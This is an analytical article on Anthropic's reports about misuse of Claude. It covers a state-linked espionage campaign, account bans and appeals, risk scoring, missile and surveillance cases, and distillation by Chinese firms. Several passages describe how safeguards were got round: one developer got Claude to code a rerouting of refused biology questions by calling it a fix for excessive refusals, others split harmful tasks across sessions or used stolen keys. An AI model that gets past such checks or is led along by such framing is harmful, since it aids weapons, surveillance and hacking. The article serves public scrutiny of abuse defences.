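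Some critics thought the lack of detail suggested a commercial motive. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quoted the security researcher Daniel Card calling the report "a marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told Senator Chris Murphy that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were playing him, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. In regulatory capture, companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves.

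Anthropic had something to gain. The report recommends that security teams use AI for defence, which is a service Anthropic sells, and Graham later used the case to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. But the report also says that spies fooled Claude and that its work was often wrong, which is poor advertising for its product. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to want independent evidence, and it may have influenced the headline and the choice of percentage, but it is a weak reason to think that Anthropic invented the attack.

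### Was it the Chinese government?

The November report did not include the evidence for its attribution, but Klein and Graham later supplied some. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham added that they took lunch breaks and that the network they used to hide their location provided technical evidence of a link to the Chinese state. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose.

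The working hours are the weakest part of this evidence. They suggest people with office jobs in a particular time zone, who could be private contractors or even employees of another country, and a careful group could fake the hours. Neither man named the holiday, so outsiders couldn't check it against a calendar. The overlap in infrastructure is potentially much stronger evidence, but only someone with access to the technical data can judge it. Anthropic's "high confidence" may well be justified, but the public has to take most of it on trust.

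Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build something private. She suggested that they had wanted Anthropic to catch them, as a message to Washington. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the hackers used Claude because American models were the best available and Claude was especially good at coding and long tasks.

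Graham's explanation is more convincing. The group worked hard to hide, which would be strange if it wanted attention. The Vietnamese case also suggests that a Chinese operator could reasonably have expected to use Claude for months before anyone noticed. Graham also credited American chip restrictions for China's lack of an equally good model, but the espionage case can't establish that.

On 14 November, Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said he was not familiar with the report, criticised "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking, according to The Star.

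### How officials responded

In the first days after the disclosure, no government agency or victim had publicly confirmed Anthropic's account. SC Media listed confirmation from agencies and from victims among the things to watch for. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reported that independent agencies had not yet confirmed the attribution.

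MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods, lists the case as *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* (C0062). The entry appears to restate Anthropic's report in the catalogue's vocabulary rather than provide independent support. Its summary cites two sources, but every technique it lists relies on the same single source, in wording that closely follows Anthropic's. MITRE is slightly more cautious about attribution, describing the group as having a "likely China nexus". It seems to go further than Anthropic in one place, where it classifies the attackers' servers as infrastructure taken over from someone else. Anthropic described only systems that the group was using.

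American politicians mostly treated the report as reliable. On 26 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Its letter cited the report and a Wall Street Journal article, and presented the case as proof of what a well-resourced state could now do with commercial AI. The headline of the committee's announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), more carefully called the operation "partially autonomous". On 2 December, Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) attributed the account to Anthropic in a letter to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they wanted to know how the government was tracking and responding to hackers' use of AI.

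Graham represented Anthropic at the hearing on 17 December. Several members described the operation as an attack on the United States. Magaziner called it the first known AI-powered attack by the Chinese government "against our country", and used it to criticise President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Anthropic's published account doesn't quite support calling the operation an attack on the United States. In his written statement, Graham referred to the targets as "foreign governments and global companies" and did not say how many of the companies were American.

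All the useful new details from the hearing came from Anthropic. The other three witnesses worked for Google, a quantum security company and an investment firm, and no government official testified about the attack. When Representative Dale Strong asked how much the Department of Homeland Security and CISA could see of incidents like this one, Graham said he was not familiar with the specifics.

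## How much does banning accounts achieve?

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), a page in its Transparency Hub. The page's January edition gave a total of 1.45 million for the second half of 2025. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024, and in August 2025 Anthropic reported 690,000 for the first half of that year.

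Banned users can appeal. The table's appeal figures for late 2025 are Anthropic's, as repeated by No AI Lockout, a campaign against account lockouts. The table leaves out early 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
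| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The totals are a poor guide to dangerous misuse because Anthropic doesn't break them down by reason. They can include people who signed up from an unsupported country, and a single reseller of Claude access may open thousands of accounts under false names. Anthropic may also be counting more kinds of ban, since the 2025 editions of the page mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy and the 2026 editions added the terms of service and the Supported Regions Policy. Anthropic doesn't explain the jump on the page, but the main reason is probably bulk removal of resellers' accounts.

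### Mistaken bans and vetted defenders

The 42,000 reversals are the clearest evidence that Anthropic bans people by mistake. They amount to about 0.4% of the bans in that period, but the true error rate could be much higher, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed and some of the rest may have been innocent. Reversals rose about 25-fold while bans rose eightfold. Either the company made mistakes in a larger share of bans, or its reviewers became more willing to admit them.

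To appeal, a user has to log in with the banned account and fill out a form, according to an Anthropic help page. The campaign No AI Lockout complains that ordinary users get "a form and silence", while a public complaint sometimes gets a platform to review the ban again. The campaign's site is weak evidence of how often this happens, but a company handling almost 400,000 appeals in six months could easily be slow or careless with some of them.

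Security researchers are especially likely to face mistaken enforcement, because testing a network's defences involves many of the same requests as attacking it. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is meant to let vetted defenders keep working. Guru and colleagues wrote that automatic safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models now block clearly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware. Riskier work that both attackers and defenders do goes through the program, so whether it is allowed depends partly on who is asking.

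Similarly, Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities seemed to be through programmes for trusted users. However, vetting makes trusted accounts worth stealing. Anthropic has already seen groups try to reach restricted models through trusted access programmes and the companies that evaluate AI.

### What were the banned users doing?

Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts gives the most detailed picture of malicious cyber activity on Claude. They matched 13,873 observed actions to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. About 69% of the users sought help developing tools for an attack, mostly malware. Only 54 used Claude for "lateral movement", which means moving between systems inside a network they had already entered.

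The researchers also gave each user a score from 0 to 100, called the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). It adds the threat the person poses, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero in any factor makes the score zero.

Suppose each part runs from 0 to 10, and someone with clear criminal intent (8) builds working malware with a lot of help from Claude (7), but investigators find no victim (0). Multiplying the parts gives zero, while adding them gives 15 out of 30. Addition suits a company that wants to catch people before they attack anyone. But because the parts are added, a high score doesn't show that an attack succeeded or was likely to, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge.

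The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the study's first six months to 56% in the next six. The typical user sought help with 16 techniques in both periods. Requests related to exploring a victim's accounts and automatically removing data became more common, while requests for help with developing tools and phishing became less common.

GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many, and several low-risk users used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score to its software, which let Claude link the stages of an attack. The MITRE catalogue had no category for this. The case is a good reason not to judge attackers by how many techniques they use.

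The rise from 33% to 56% is harder to interpret. Anthropic did the scoring from its own summaries of what each user had done. The study selected accounts with detailed records, which may have favoured hands-on attacks because they can leave more detail than a single request for malware. The researchers accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Claude also improved during the year, so the part of the score for its contribution could have risen even if users' intentions hadn't changed. The study also treats each account as a separate actor, although one person can run dozens.

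Guru and colleagues also concluded that the number of attackers using AI was growing, but a hand-picked sample of banned accounts can't establish that. The sample can't show whether the bans deterred anyone either, because it leaves out people who stayed away or went undetected. The study is more useful for working out what to look for, and Anthropic updated its classifiers to catch the behaviour associated with the highest scores.

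### What does "disrupted" mean?

Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report that it had disrupted the activity in every case, and in the weapons section that its bans had "shut down the whole operation". That description fits some of the cases much better than others.

Bans worked best when the user still needed Claude and had not yet reached anyone. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account being used to build a system that would sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning. Anthropic linked the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The project was still a pilot, and its more than 255 invented personas had apparently not been used. Anthropic also said it stopped several influence operations, including GTG-54002, before they could build an audience, although such operations often fail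 to build one anyway.

Bans achieve much less once Claude has helped someone finish a piece of software. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform that covers all three national mobile networks and roughly 25 million SIM cards. The service could request a dossier on any phone number without showing a court order. Anthropic banned the consultant but acknowledged that the ban had not affected the deployment of the platform, which runs on the service's own computers with a different AI model.

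A group in northern Yemen (GTG-87001) used Claude Code in place of software engineers on its missile programmes. One of its goals was a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 km. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic's ban took away that help, but the group had already built simulation tools that work offline. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had produced an operational weapon. The ban probably slowed the group down without shutting down the whole operation.

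Account bans can come too late to prevent harm. Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so closing an account the next day would not have stopped the takeover. In another attack, they took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. Anthropic's warnings to victims may have limited the damage, but they could not get the data back.

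### Stolen keys, new accounts and other models

The ShinyHunters affiliates also stole API keys from companies they broke into and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacker with political motives (GTG-50029) ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. Anthropic can't solve this simply by banning the accounts, because they belong to innocent customers. It has to separate the thief's requests from the customer's, or get the customer to replace the key.

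The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. From one campaign platform they took about 140,000 records, some of which revealed people's political opinions. They combined the stolen material with older leaks in a dark web search engine, where anyone could look up people connected with the political movement the hacktivist opposed. Anthropic said it had disrupted the hacking campaign, but cutting off access to Claude does not remove those records.

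Other users came back after being banned. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform for virologists described earlier, and worked with partners to take down the network that hid their location, but the operator regained access within days. The platform's developer also changed it so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. The developer got Claude to write much of the code for this by describing it as a fix for excessive refusals.

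Blocking a request can achieve more than banning the person who made it. A researcher outside the US spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments that could make bird flu better adapted to mammals. Anthropic's biology classifiers kept this work on its weakest models, and Anthropic judged that these models had given only limited help. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable because the safeguards spoiled the results, but its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model. The safeguards were also less reliable when users split harmful work into small tasks spread over several sessions.

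### Rival companies copying Claude

Zhipu appears in the report's section on distillation. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to rivals distilling Claude without permission, through accounts opened with false identities and stolen payment cards or keys.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June letter to American officials, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, Anthropic accused Alibaba of generating another 29 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five.

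| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

If these figures are right, they are the strongest evidence in the report that bans don't stop a well-funded organisation. Anthropic exposed Moonshot and DeepSeek in February, yet each was apparently using Claude on a huge scale by the summer. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic has since had Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the stolen text less useful for training.

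Anthropic also accused Moonshot of passing off Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi. Over ten days, Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One customer, whom Anthropic considered likely to have links to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance footage of a particular person. Anthropic said it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers that it was forwarding their requests. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, points out that how much Moonshot relied on Claude depends on what share of its requests it forwarded. Anthropic's figures don't show what that share was.

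Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September accusations, and DeepSeek didn't answer an inquiry made outside office hours, according to 林. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment in June. It quoted Tian Feng, a former research dean at SenseTime, who said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" for Chinese competitors. SenseTime was among the companies Anthropic accused in September.

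On 9 September, the day before Anthropic's report, China's commerce ministry rejected similar accusations from Washington as groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry had made both arguments in an earlier statement about Kimi K3, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Bloomberg that the company uses distillation too, but the ministry's defence of the technique doesn't address Anthropic's complaint about false identities and stolen keys.

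Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping unauthorised distillation, which Klein argued lets competitors shorten their research and charge lower prices. Fortune (2026) reported that the Alibaba accusation and Anthropic's request for stronger export controls had improved the prospects of a bill to restrict foreign access to American technology through cloud services. An earlier Fortune article mentioned the complaint alongside Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models.

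Anthropic also argues on safety grounds that a copied model gains Claude's abilities without its safeguards. It says its own research found that distillation can improve a model's dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. That would be a serious risk, but the report doesn't describe the experiments. The alleged fraud is good reason to ban the accounts regardless of the safety argument. But including these cases alongside missile software and the surveillance of dissidents makes a commercial dispute look more like a security threat.

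### Can outsiders check the 2026 report?

The September 2026 report is easier to check than the November 2025 one, which critics faulted for publishing no indicators of compromise. For several cases, it lists internet addresses, domains or other traces that defenders can look for in their own records. Few of these traces can show that an attacker used Claude; that evidence is likely to be only in Anthropic's records.

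The report also cites outside support for parts of several cases. For example, INPACT confirmed the identities of people involved in the Central African radio operation. Another such case is GTG-20006, a spying operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic considered it consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a group of Russian state hackers. To reach hotel guests' devices, the spies broke into companies that run the hotels' Wi-Fi, a method Microsoft had described in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's account of the method, but not its claims about how much of the work AI did.

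In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories found a brochure for an S2T surveillance product in leaked files from the Colombian military. Anthropic says its findings in the S2T case "independently corroborate" that investigation. The match makes it more believable that S2T was behind the account, but Anthropic's investigators compared what they saw with the published brochure, so the two sources aren't completely independent.

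There is some official support for the claims about distillation. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* noted that three American security agencies had accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation earlier the same week. But the agencies may have relied partly on information from American AI companies, so their advisory isn't necessarily independent evidence.

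Readers can compare Anthropic's reports with other developers' only in places. OpenAI also rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, so their reach can be compared across the two companies' reports. Anthropic's cyber scores come from its own method, ARiES, so they are hard to compare with anyone else's. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has warned about distillation since early 2025 and that Google published its own tracker of distillation attempts in 2026.

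The European Union's Digital Services Act requires Anthropic to report on content moderation, enforcement and complaints for certain features of Claude.ai. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers user reports, the company's systems for detecting violations, and its search provider's blocking of illegal web links. Anthropic wrote in September that it publishes its threat intelligence reports because it believes it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services. It doesn't present them as part of its duty under the Act.
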